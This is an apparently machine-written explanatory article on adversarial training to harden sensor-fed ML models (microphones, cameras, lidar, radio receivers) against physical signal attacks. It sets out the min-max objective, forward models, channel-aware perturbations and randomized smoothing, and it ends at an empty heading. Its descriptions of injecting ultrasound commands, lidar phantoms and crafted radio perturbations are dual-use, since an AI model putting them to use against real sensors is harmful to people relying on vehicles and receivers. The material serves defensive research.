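# Adversarial training against attacks on sensors and signal waveforms

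## What is a sensor-level attack, and what does adversarial training do about it?

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within set limits, to increase the model's error, and the model learns to give the correct answer anyway. Researchers developed the method mostly on photographs, where the alterations are small changes to pixel values. But many models take their input from a microphone, camera, radio receiver, radar or lidar (which measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses). Someone who can reach such a sensor with sound, light or radio waves can change the model's input without breaking into a computer.

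A sensor-level attack changes what a sensor measures by sending it a physical signal. For example, ultrasound can make a microphone record a command that nobody in the room heard. An injection attack makes a sensor report something that is not there, as when laser pulses make a car's lidar report a vehicle on an empty road. A removal attack makes a sensor miss something that is there. Adversarial training prepares a model for the alterations its designers included in training but gives little reliable protection against others, so its usefulness depends heavily on how these signals change a measurement before it reaches the model.

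### From the scene to the model

When someone speaks a command to a robot, the microphone's transducer, the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one, produces a faint voltage that follows the air pressure. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, and a filter suppresses frequencies outside the intended range. An analog-to-digital converter then reads the voltage at regular intervals and stores each reading as a number. This series of numbers is the waveform. Software usually computes features from it, such as the strength of each frequency in each fraction of a second, and passes these to a speech-recognition model. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, describes the same basic parts in modern sensors generally. In a camera, the transducer responds to light, and an image processor corrects the digitised picture before any model receives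 it.

A digital attack edits the stored input directly, with no physical signal. If the attacker edits the final input to the model, such as the pixels or the table of frequencies, the change reaches the model exactly as computed. A digital attack can also make a numerically exact edit to the digitised waveform, but the features are calculated afterwards, and that calculation may remove some of the change. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* that attacks crafted against models of a radio signal over time do not necessarily work on models that take its frequencies as input.

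In a sensor-level attack, the attacker controls only what leaves the loudspeaker, laser or antenna. The signal must then cross the channel, which is everything that alters it on the way to the receiver, such as fading, echoes and delay. Adesina and colleagues stress that a wireless attacker cannot directly change the classifier's input. The channel weakens the signal and shifts its phase, so an alteration computed to push the model towards an error may no longer do so when it arrives. An attack that works over the air, through real space to the receiver or microphone, has therefore passed a harder test than one that works on a file.

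The hardware then adds distortions, some of which help the attacker. A microphone is meant to pick up frequencies from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but its response to a strong signal $x$ is not perfectly proportional. Xiao and colleagues write it as $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \cdots$, and the squared term can turn suitably shaped ultrasound into an audible-range signal inside the circuit. Electromagnetic interference can bypass the transducer, because the wires behind it act as unintended antennas. Cryptography does not help at this stage because, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) explain in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, it can secure the link between two digital chips but cannot authenticate the measurement itself.

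Surveys define the boundaries of the field differently. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cover only signals outside a sensor's intended operation, which leaves out most lidar spoofing, since the spoofer sends the kind of pulse that the lidar expects. The term sensor-level attack covers both kinds of signal. It does not cover a sticker on a road sign, because the camera measures the scene correctly and the model misclassifies it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, groups sensor-level attacks with attacks like the sticker in one category, perception and sensor attacks, which contains 29 of its 58 recorded attacks. Such a count overstates how much work deals with physical signals sent to sensors.

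### The min-max objective

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

where $W$ is the worst loss that the attacker can cause on a single input:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

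Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which such pairs come. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are written $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. The alteration $\delta$ must come from the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$, which contains every alteration the assumed attacker can make. For each input, the inner maximum $W$ is the largest loss that a permitted alteration can cause. Training seeks the weights that make the average of $W$ over the data (the $\mathbb{E}$) as small as possible.

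Nobody can try every member of $\mathcal{S}$, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. Suppose that each pixel takes a value from 0 to 255 and that the attacker may shift it by at most 8, a common limit in this literature. Each round begins at a random point within these limits. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss for each pixel, and moves every pixel a fixed small step in that direction. It then projects the image back within the limits by returning any pixel that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, a pixel that was 120 in the original image and has moved to 129 returns to 128. After several such steps, the algorithm has an altered image with a high loss, and it updates the weights with an ordinary training step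 on that image and its original, correct label. The next round has to attack the new weights from scratch, so the method takes several times as much computation as normal training.

The procedure finds a high point of the loss, but not provably the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained model kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The 46% is low, given how mild the permitted changes are.

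If training makes the loss small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model, including those nobody has thought of yet. This guarantee does not cover alterations outside $\mathcal{S}$.

### Why a small pixel-wise limit fits sensors badly

Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes, $\mathcal{S}$, to capture images that look alike to a person, and they said that richer notions of similarity remained to be studied. An attacker with a laser does not have to keep the images looking alike. Many cameras read out an image row by row, so a laser that flickers during the read-out adds coloured stripes to the picture. A stripe can take a band of pixels from nearly black to full brightness, a change of about 200 steps where the usual limit is 8. Raising the limit to 200 would not solve the problem, because the assumed attacker could then repaint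 almost the whole image, leaving no correct answer for the model to learn.

In another respect, the pixel-wise set is too large. It includes any fine-grained pattern over the whole picture, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values that can be set separately. A laser pointed at a lens can produce almost none of these patterns. In *Phantom Menace*, a study of robots under sensor attack, Lu, Chen and colleagues simulate the stripes by varying little more than the mix of colours and a weight for the strength. The physically possible alterations form a thin, oddly shaped region that extends far from the clean image, and a small box around that image contains almost none of it.

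A lidar outputs a list of points in space, and a phantom vehicle lengthens that list, so there is no fixed array to add $\delta$ to. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated lidar attacks, builds phantoms of 100 to 1,000 points from recorded returns of real vehicles and drops every phantom point that would lie behind all the real surfaces along the same ray. Its removal attack deletes 90 to 100% of the points, but only within a limited angular sector aimed at the target. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, reports that real lidar spoofing is also limited in the number of points and to a narrow angle, and that it is difficult to place a phantom closer than 5 metres against modern sensors.

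Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a notation that copes better. They write $g_v(x)$ for the input after an attack $v$, where $g_v$ can be any transformation, and require the result to stay within the legitimate domain of the signal. Put into the objective, this gives

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}} L(\theta,\, g_v(x),\, y)\right]$$

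where $\mathcal{V}$ holds the signals that the attacker can actually send and $g_v(x)$ comes from a forward model, a calculation of what the sensor would record. The label $y$ stays as it was, because the road is still empty however convincing the phantom looks.

Evidence that the choice of set matters in practice comes from stickers and similar objects in front of cameras, so it applies to signals sent to sensors only by analogy. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that standard adversarial training with projected gradient descent did little against three well-known physical attacks. They then let the training attacker place one small rectangle in the image and fill it with the worst pattern it could find. Models trained on this set resisted the physical attacks far better, even though the rectangle did not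 exactly match any of them.

A better training set cannot recover information that the attack has destroyed. In the ATLAS tests, the attack deleted every point within a 20-degree sector, and all nine detectors, none of them trained for this, missed the target in 94 to 100% of cases. A model may still infer a hidden car from earlier frames or another sensor, but it cannot do so from the blank sector alone.

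### Training that looks similar

Several procedures are called adversarial training even though they lack the inner maximum. The most common is training on a fixed library of attacks. Lu and colleagues recorded or reconstructed the effects of lasers, projectors, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference on camera images. They then mixed attacked data into training at a rate of 0.3, picking one of six camera attacks at random and a random strength for each. They call this adversarial training, as papers on sensor attacks often do, but no step searches for the alteration that hurts the current model most. Their framework does search for damaging attack parameters, but they used that search to set up the physical tests.

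Library training replaces the formula's maximum over $\mathcal{V}$ with an average over the attacks in the library. If 95 out of 100 laser settings leave a model unharmed and five defeat it, the average loss looks fine, but an attacker can use one of the five. A library has the advantage that every recorded attack is physically possible, whereas a worst-case search is only as good as its forward model. But a library gives no reason to expect protection against attacks outside it. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), a study of face recognition, provides limited evidence of this problem. Models trained on one sticker resisted that sticker better, but when the attackers switched to a different one, their success rate differed by no more than about 3% from the undefended case.

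Random noise augmentation is an even weaker substitute for an attacker. The noise is drawn without regard to the model's errors, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost never close to a harmful one. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was considerably higher at the points their attack reached than at random points within the same limits. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports another problem with random augmentation. Varied lighting in training seemed to make a robot model robust to a spotlight attack in simulation, but real-world experiments revealed that the model had merely stopped using colour.

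A search for difficult scenarios optimises or samples for failure by changing the scene, such as by placing an obstacle awkwardly, adding an unfamiliar object or moving the camera. The sensor still measures these changes accurately, so training on such scenes may be worth doing for safety but includes no false measurements.

### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share while the model is under a stated attack. There is often a trade-off between the two, and the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) notes that adversarial training tends to degrade performance on ordinary data. A robust accuracy figure can't be interpreted unless the attack is named. Even then, it is only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest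 attack in the same perturbation set. Testing several attacks separately can also overstate robustness. If one attack fools the model on 30% of inputs and a second fools it on a different 30%, each test gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each input reduces it to 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends reporting accuracy under the best attack on each input.

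Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack causes the intended error. It does not always equal 100% minus robust accuracy, because the attacker may intend one particular error and the rate may count only selected attempts. In ATLAS, an injection succeeds if the detector draws a box that overlaps the phantom by at least 0.7, measured as shared volume divided by combined volume. A removal succeeds if no box overlaps the real target by that much. For removals, Zhang and colleagues count only frames in which the simulated attack device fired, so their rate measures how often removal succeeds once the device has fired, not how often a whole attack would succeed.

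An attack can succeed often while barely lowering a detector's overall score. In ATLAS, a detector that combines eight successive lidar frames scored 74.4 on the benchmark's usual measure of detection quality without an attack and 74.1 under the hardest injection attack, which succeeded 54% of the time. One phantom among thousands of correctly detected vehicles hardly changes the average, but it may make the car brake.

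These numbers also depend on how hard the tester tried to break the model. An adaptive attack is designed specifically for the defended model by someone who knows the defence, and it is limited only by the stated assumptions about what the attacker can do. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences this way, even though the researchers who proposed them had attempted adaptive tests of their own. When the target is a sensor, the adaptive attacker knows the model's new weights but is still limited to the same laser power. Adaptive attacks therefore differ from unseen attacks, which are left out of training. An adaptive attack can stay well inside the perturbation set and use a type of signal that the training included, yet defeat the model at a setting that the training never found.

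## How can a physical attack be turned into training examples?

Training against a physical signal starts from the forward model, which now has to include the conditions under which the signal travels:

$$y = g(x, a, c)$$

Here $x$ is the scene in front of the sensor, $a$ is the attacker's signal (previously $v$), and $c$ stands for conditions that the attacker does not control and may not know, such as distance, echoes, delay and noise. The result $y$ is the input that reaches the model, so the correct label (previously $y$) is now $t$.

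For a radio receiver, $g$ can be a one-line formula. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) write the received signal as $H_1x + H_2a + n$, where $x$ is the legitimate transmission, $a$ is the attacker's signal, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the channels from the transmitter and the attacker to the receiver, and $n$ is noise. For most other sensors, $g$ is a program. For a microphone it simulates the room, for lidar it traces each laser ray to the first surface it hits, and for a camera it should include the lens and the image processor.

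The training objective still searches over signals instead of pixels, but it gains an average over these conditions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\; L(\theta,\, g(x,a,c),\, t)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ replaces $\mathcal{V}$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the distribution of conditions. For each scene, the formula gives the single signal that does the most damage on average over the conditions.

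Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, proposed a closely related objective for snow, haze and changes of lighting, with no attacker involved. Their function $G(x, \delta)$ turns, for example, a photograph taken in clear weather into a snowy one, and $\delta$ controls the snow. If $G(x,\delta)$ is $x+\delta$ with a small $\delta$, the objective reduces to ordinary adversarial training on pixels. Searching over $\delta$ can be a much smaller problem than searching over pixels, since Robey and colleagues gave $\delta$ eight adjustable numbers for colour photographs with about 150,000 values. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the same objective.

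### A worked example

The channel alone can determine whether a classifier is safe. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score from two numbers using the weights $w = (1, 3)$. On one input, the correct class wins by a margin of 1, so an attacker has to lower the score by more than 1 to cause an error. The attacker's signal $a$ has a length of at most 0.5, and the channel $H = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.1)$ lets through 90% of its first component and 10% of its second.

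What arrives is $Ha$, and it changes the score by $w'Ha$, which equals $(H'w)'a$ (the prime marks the transpose). For a signal of fixed length, this change is largest when $a$ lies along $H'w = (0.9, 0.3)$, so the largest loss of score is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.474$$

The classifier still gives the correct answer by a comfortable margin. An attacker who could edit the input directly, with an alteration of the same length, would lower the score by $0.5 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} = 1.581$, which is enough to cause an error.

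Kim and colleagues arrive at the same rule for neural networks, with the gradient of the loss replacing $w$. Because radio samples are complex numbers, the channel's complex conjugate also replaces $H'$. Two strategies that are more obvious do worse in the example. The table omits minus signs because every signal in it points in the direction that lowers the score.

| Attacker's choice | Signal sent | Signal received | Score lost |
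|---|---|---|---|
| Best signal for this channel | (0.474, 0.158) | (0.427, 0.016) | 0.474 |
| Ignore the channel | (0.158, 0.474) | (0.142, 0.047) | 0.285 |
| Invert the channel | (0.019, 0.500) | (0.017, 0.050) | 0.167 |
| Edit the input directly | none | (0.158, 0.474) | 1.581 |

Inverting the channel means boosting whatever it weakens, so that the ideal alteration arrives undistorted, but this uses nearly all the power on the component that hardly gets through. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, channel inversion also did worse than their rule, and at low power the attacks computed without accounting for the channel left accuracy close to its normal level.

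Both kinds of mismatch matter for training. If the training examples ignore the channel, none of them produces a loss above 0.285, so a margin of 0.3 would look sufficient. If they are unrestricted input edits, training will reduce the weight of 3, even though it applies to the measurement the attacker can barely change, and the model will lose useful information in exchange for protection it did not need.

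### The training loop

With a differentiable $g$, the whole procedure is short:

```
repeat until training ends:
    take a batch of scenes x with labels t
    start from a random signal a in A for each scene
    repeat K times:
        draw m conditions c1, ..., cm
        d = average gradient of L(θ, g(x, a, ci), t) with respect to a
        a = the signal in A nearest to (a + step × d)
    draw new conditions c
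    adjust θ to lower L(θ, g(x, a, c), t) + λ × L(θ, g(x, 0, c), t)
```

The last term sets $a$ to 0, which represents no attack, so it keeps the model accurate on normal measurements. Robey and colleagues use such a term with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

The inner loop takes a lot of computation. With 10 steps and 8 conditions per step, it runs forwards and backwards through $g$ and the model 80 times before each weight update. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, estimate that even ordinary adversarial training, which has no $g$ and no conditions to average over, takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training.

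### Averaging over unknown conditions

The inner average comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who call it expectation over transformation. They wanted to make objects that fool an image classifier from any side, because ordinary adversarial images tend to stop working when the camera moves. At each step, their algorithm draws a set of camera distances, rotations and backgrounds and renders the object under each. It then averages the gradients across these views and adjusts the pattern on the object's surface. Each set contained 40 views, and because rendering was slow, the algorithm reused up to 80% of them in the next step.

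"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern was optimised to fool a classifier on average across many simulated views. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different sides. A baseball made the same way was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100. The turtle is not a sensor-level attack, and neither is a sticker on a road sign, but the same method can average over the possible echoes of a radio signal or the possible delays of a sound.

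A crude approximation of real cameras, lighting and printers was enough for Athalye and colleagues. For example, their printer reproduced colours badly, so they added random colour errors to the conditions, and the pattern still worked. But the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution generally requires a larger alteration. In the extreme case where the conditions replace every pixel with a random value, no alteration works.

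A wide distribution helps an attacker prepare for uncertain conditions, but it can hurt a defender by weakening the training examples. Suppose that the channel in the worked example also reverses the sign of the attacker's signal at random, half of the time. Any signal then raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the average loss of score is zero for every signal, and a search that maximises this average finds nothing. Yet an attacker who can measure the sign before transmitting can still lower the score by 0.474.

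Training against that attacker requires the average and the maximum to change places:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} L(\theta,\, g(x,a,c),\, t)\Big]$$

This quantity is never smaller than the original one, since an attacker who knows the conditions can always ignore them. The training loop now draws $c$ once for each scene and holds it fixed during the search. An attacker who can wait for a favourable moment is stronger still, and modelling one requires a maximum over $c$ as well.

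Kim and colleagues consider attackers with and without exact knowledge of the channel. For an attacker without it, they draw many possible channels, compute the best signal for each and send the main direction these signals share. This averages the attacks rather than the loss, which takes less computation but only approximates the formula. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) is an early example of training on the averaged loss itself, though its attacks alter pixels. Its search raises the summed loss over a set of crops of the image (nine for handwritten digits), so an alteration has to keep working when the image is cropped to be useful.

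### Limits on the attacker's signal

The set $\mathcal{A}$ expresses the limits of the attacker's hardware as constraints that the search can enforce after each step. The usual power limit caps the sum of the signal's squared values. If a step exceeds the cap, the algorithm scales the whole signal down. The cap has to apply to the signal as sent, as in Kim and colleagues' formulation. If it applied to the signal as received, the channel would no longer affect the optimization, and the attacker's result in the worked example would again be 1.581.

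It also matters whether the cap on the attack's energy applies to the total or to each moment separately. If only the total is capped, an attacker can concentrate all the energy in the few moments when the model is weakest, which a real transmitter may be unable to do. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) allow either kind of cap in their study of the kind of body scanner used at airports, *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*.

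The algorithm can easily enforce a bandwidth limit by converting the signal to frequencies, setting those outside the permitted band to zero and converting it back. If it then scales the power, it gets exactly the nearest signal that satisfies both the bandwidth and power limits. The signal must also be smooth, because a loudspeaker cannot jump between arbitrary values from one sample to the next. The designer can cap the difference between neighbouring values, but it is simpler to let the search choose values at a few points in time and interpolate between them, which also leaves fewer numbers to search over.

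A delay that the attacker chooses is part of the signal $a$, while an uncontrolled delay is one of the conditions $c$. Averaging over uncontrolled delays also makes attacks smoother without an explicit smoothness limit. For example, a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 reverses its sign if it arrives one sample late, so averaging cancels it, while slower patterns remain.

An attacker also cannot react to a signal that has not yet arrived. Kim and colleagues' strongest attacks assume that the attacker knows the receiver's input and transmits in perfect sync with it. They concede that this is impractical and also compute a single signal that works on many inputs. Training on the stronger attacks is cautious but risks the unnecessary loss of accuracy described above.

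### Four ways to find the signal

If every stage of $g$ is differentiable, the search can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacker's signal. The chain rule gives this gradient by working back from the model's input through the feature calculation, the receiver and the channel. Dorje and colleagues do this for a scanner that builds an image from echoes recorded at 31,250 positions. They wrote the calculation from received waveforms to image as a differentiable program. The search adjusts the strength and phase of the attacker's signal at each position until the image resembles one the attacker has chosen.

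Dorje and colleagues attack the scanner without training a defence, but a training loop could use the same gradients. Using the scanner itself in the loop would be impractical, since one high-resolution scan can take hours. They too fed measured waveforms into a simulation. This approach requires writing $g$ in differentiable form and running a forward and backward pass through it at every step. As with pixels, the search may miss the worst attack. It also stalls at any stage with a hard threshold or rounding, where the gradient is zero or undefined. Photorealistic simulators usually provide no gradients, so *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) joins one to a differentiable renderer. This framework optimises the surfaces of objects, not signals sent to a sensor.

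Often one stage of the sensor's processing is a sealed chip, so gradients can't be computed through it directly. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) faced this problem with the proprietary image processors in car cameras. They trained a neural network to imitate the processor, using pairs of raw and processed images, and took gradients from the network instead. The network's images looked right, but attacks computed with it often failed on the real processor. A network can produce nearly the same outputs as another function and still respond differently to small changes in the input.

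To correct this, Phan and colleagues attacked the imitation, ran the altered raw images through the real processor, and trained the imitation further on the resulting pairs. With the correction, attacks aimed at a specific processor succeeded 92% of the time. But the correction only holds for images close to those used to make it. In adversarial training the classifier's weak points shift as its weights change, so a designer would probably have to repeat the correction many times, and would need the hardware each time. Even then, the search finds at best the worst case for the imitation, which may not be the worst case for the real processor. To limit the damage, the designer can use the imitation only to steer the search, then put the finished signal through the real stage and train on the output. An error in the imitation then makes the example weaker, but the example is still one that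 the real stage can produce.

Another option is to train a second neural network, a generator, to produce the attacks. It turns random numbers into a signal, which the algorithm scales to the power limit and passes through randomly drawn conditions. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on the generator's signals. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (Sinha and Soysal, 2023) uses this method for radio. A trained generator produces each new attack in a single pass, without a search. Most of the computation goes into training it, possibly several times, because a generator fitted to the old classifier may be harmless to the new one. If the generator has no information about the scene, as in Sinha and Soysal's paper, it is trained to produce signals that do damage on average over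 all scenes. The worst signal for each scene does at least as much damage, and usually more.

In the simplest approach, which needs no gradients, the designer draws the attack's parameters at random, calculates the result and trains on it. Replaying recordings, such as laser patterns captured by the real camera, also removes the need for $g$, because the sensor has already produced the result that $g$ would calculate, but recording takes time. Dyrmishi and colleagues use the term "adversarial retraining" for the one-off version, in which the designer attacks the training data once, adds the results and trains again.

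Keeping only the worst of several random draws approximates the maximum better than a single draw does. In the earlier example, where five out of 100 laser settings defeat the model, one draw has a 5% chance of hitting one of the five. The chance rises to 40% with ten draws and 92% with fifty. When an attack has only one or two parameters, the designer can instead try a fine grid of settings and find the worst case to within the grid's spacing, which a gradient search cannot guarantee. Grids soon become impractical as parameters are added, because with ten values per parameter, two parameters require 100 trials and eight require 100 million.

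Robey and colleagues compared random draws with gradient search on photographs of house numbers, training on dark images and testing on bright ones. Training on the worst of 20 random draws gave 83.2% accuracy, while gradient search gave 81.9% with one step and 76.3% with fifty. The test images were naturally bright photographs, and the experiment did not look for the brightness that would hurt each model most, so it doesn't show that random draws are better against an attacker. The "worst" draw is also mild because, according to the published pseudocode, the algorithm keeps the draw with the highest total loss over a whole batch of images, not the worst draw for each image.

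### Does it matter that researchers still edit pixels?

Much of this work is done entirely on a computer. A researcher may add stripes to a stored picture or delete points from a stored lidar scan and describe the result as a sensor attack. One can fairly object that editing stored data is by definition a digital attack, and that success in training on such edits is little evidence of how a model would handle attacks made with real lasers or loudspeakers.

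But the model only receives $y$, so the training is identical if an edit produces the same $y$ as the physical signal would have. Wu and colleagues' rectangles were edited pixels too, and the models trained on them resisted physical attacks. So which inputs the edits cover matters more than which array the researcher edits. The objection still applies when the edits come from an inaccurate forward model.

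Pasting an alteration onto a finished picture often skips part of $g$. A bright stripe added this way leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. In a real camera, the stripe can make the automatic exposure darken everything else, and it also passes through noise reduction and sharpening. Phan and colleagues point out that such processing can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it or create a new one. They made alterations that fooled a classifier behind one image processor but not the same classifier behind another. An edit made after the processing cannot reproduce that difference. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing attacks in simulated scenes, notes a similar weakness in research on adversarial patterns for objects, where pasting the pattern onto an already rendered image can leave errors.

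The size of the gap is known for a few attacks. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), a camouflage pattern for vehicles lost about 10% of its success rate between a driving simulator and a test with a scale model. The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the simulated and real scenes. A defender is safer when the simulator overestimates an attack, but it can also underestimate one. In the worked example, if the designer measures the channel's second gain as 0.1 when it is really 0.6, the designer expects a largest loss of 0.474. The true figure is 1.006, just enough to break the classifier.

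Robey and colleagues tested how the quality of $G$ affects training. They trained a model to turn low-contrast pictures of house numbers into high-contrast ones, saved copies of it at eight stages, from 10 training steps to 4,000, and trained a classifier with each copy. The copy saved after 10 steps produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one with ordinary training. Robustness rose as the model improved. In their main comparison on this task, training on the worst of several draws reached 74.3% accuracy on high-contrast pictures, compared with 55.9% for ordinary training.

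Researchers accept unrealistic examples because they are faster to compute, and adversarial training needs a new set in every round. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments on text, network traffic and malware, realistic attacks took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long to compute as unrealistic ones. The realistic malware attack took 45.3 seconds per example, so 50,000 examples would take 26 days, compared with under two minutes for the unrealistic attack.

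Training on unrealistic examples effectively protected a detector of malicious network traffic against realistic attacks. It helped a little for text and not at all for malware, and generating more examples did not change this. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, unrealistic examples helped to the extent that they moved an input in the same direction as the realistic attack and about as far. None of the three domains involves a sensor, but the comparison would be easy to repeat for one. A designer could record a few dozen physical attacks and check whether the edited examples change the model's input in the same direction and by a similar amount, before committing weeks of computation to them.

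## What has been shown for radio receivers?

Adversarial training has made simulated radio receivers more accurate under attack, mainly against the kinds of perturbation included in training. Radio seems like an easy case for this method because the forward model is often a one-line formula and a computer can generate labelled signals with little effort. However, every study described in detail below added the perturbation to the signal on a computer, and none transmitted one to a real receiver, although several of the papers call their attacks over-the-air.

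### How a radio signal enters a neural network

A transmitter sends data by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a radio wave, and the scheme it uses is called the modulation. In QPSK, a common scheme, the phase takes one of four values, so each symbol carries two bits. QAM16 uses 16 combinations of amplitude and phase, and QAM64 uses 64. Modulation classification means identifying the scheme from the received signal alone, for instance when monitoring unknown transmitters.

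A receiver stores each sample of the signal as a complex number $I + jQ$. The number's distance from zero gives the amplitude, and its angle gives the phase. Most neural networks take real numbers as input, so software turns 128 complex samples into a 2 by 128 array, with the $I$ values in one row and the $Q$ values in the other. Machine-learning papers call these rows channels, like the colour channels of an image. They are unrelated to the radio channel that the signal travels through.

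In the simplest model, the radio channel multiplies every sample by one complex number $h$, which scales the signal by $|h|$ and rotates its phase by an angle $\varphi$. If an attacker computes the perturbation that would work best when added directly to the classifier's input, and transmits it unchanged, the channel multiplies the perturbation's effect on a linear classifier's score by $|h|\cos\varphi$. If the channel halves the amplitude and rotates the phase by 60 degrees, a quarter of the effect remains. At 90 degrees the perturbation has no effect, and at 180 degrees it pushes the score towards the correct answer.

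### Measuring the attacker's power

Most radio studies state the strength of an attack as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{perturbation}}}{P_{\text{signal}}}$$

At −10 dB, the power ratio is $10^{-10/10} = 0.1$, so the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power and about 32% of its amplitude. Each further 10 dB reduction divides the perturbation's power by ten, and each 3 dB reduction roughly halves it.

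Some papers instead report the perturbation-to-noise ratio. Subtracting the signal-to-noise ratio from it gives the PSR. For example, when the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation as strong as the noise has a PSR of −10 dB.

Sinha and Soysal use the attacker's power as it arrives at the receiver, not as it is sent, so a distant attacker may need a powerful transmitter to reach even a low PSR.

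### Channel-aware attacks and training with noise

Research on defences usually starts from Kim and colleagues' work on channel-aware attacks. They used RML2016.10a, a dataset of 220,000 software-generated signals with eleven modulation types, and a small network with two convolutional layers. Their simulated channel included fading, loss over distance and random shadowing by obstacles.

Kim and colleagues showed that an attack has to account for the channel. They also found that a perturbation computed for the channel to one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. To fool both with one transmission, the attacker had to combine the gradients from both classifiers, each adjusted for its own channel.

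They then took away the attacker's information piece by piece. Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the signal. A fixed perturbation built from 40 previously collected signals, with exact knowledge of the channel, did more damage than attacks built knowing only how the channel varies. An attacker who also guessed the classifier's architecture wrong did about as well at high power as one who ignored the channel.

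This suggests that defenders should first work on getting a realistic distribution of channels. Kim and colleagues, however, chose not to use adversarial training, because the receiver would need to know what kind of attack to expect. That is a good objection to training on a library of attacks. It is a weaker objection to training with a worst-case search, which needs a power limit and a channel model but not the attacker's algorithm.

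As a defence, they made $k$ copies of each training signal, added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the copies, and trained on those as well. With ten copies and $\sigma$ at 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier was more accurate than the original classifier at every attack power they tested. Larger noise lowered accuracy against weak perturbations but raised it against strong ones. More copies also helped but made training longer.

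This result is unexpected because random noise is usually a poor substitute for an attack. Kim and colleagues note that their network had more parameters than training samples, so almost any extra data could have improved it. Part of the gain is therefore probably due to ordinary data augmentation, and a classifier trained on far more signals might gain less.

The second part of the defence runs when the receiver is in use. It makes 20 copies of the received signal, adds noise to each and classifies them. A statistical test then checks whether the most common answer could be ahead by chance. In one example, an attack had made a QAM64 signal look like QAM16. Of the 20 noisy copies, 14 were classified as QAM64 and six as QAM16. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 11.5% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, so the classifier gave no answer even though the majority was right.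 It would have answered if the split had been 15 to five. In another example, all 20 copies were classified correctly.

This method, known as randomized smoothing, can certify an answer against every received perturbation below a certain total power, whatever channel it crossed. But for a given split of votes, this limit is proportional to $\sigma$, so the small noise levels that improved accuracy at all powers also give the lowest limits. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the test on these two signals but don't report what share of signals it certifies or up to what power.

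### Training with a generator that knows the channel

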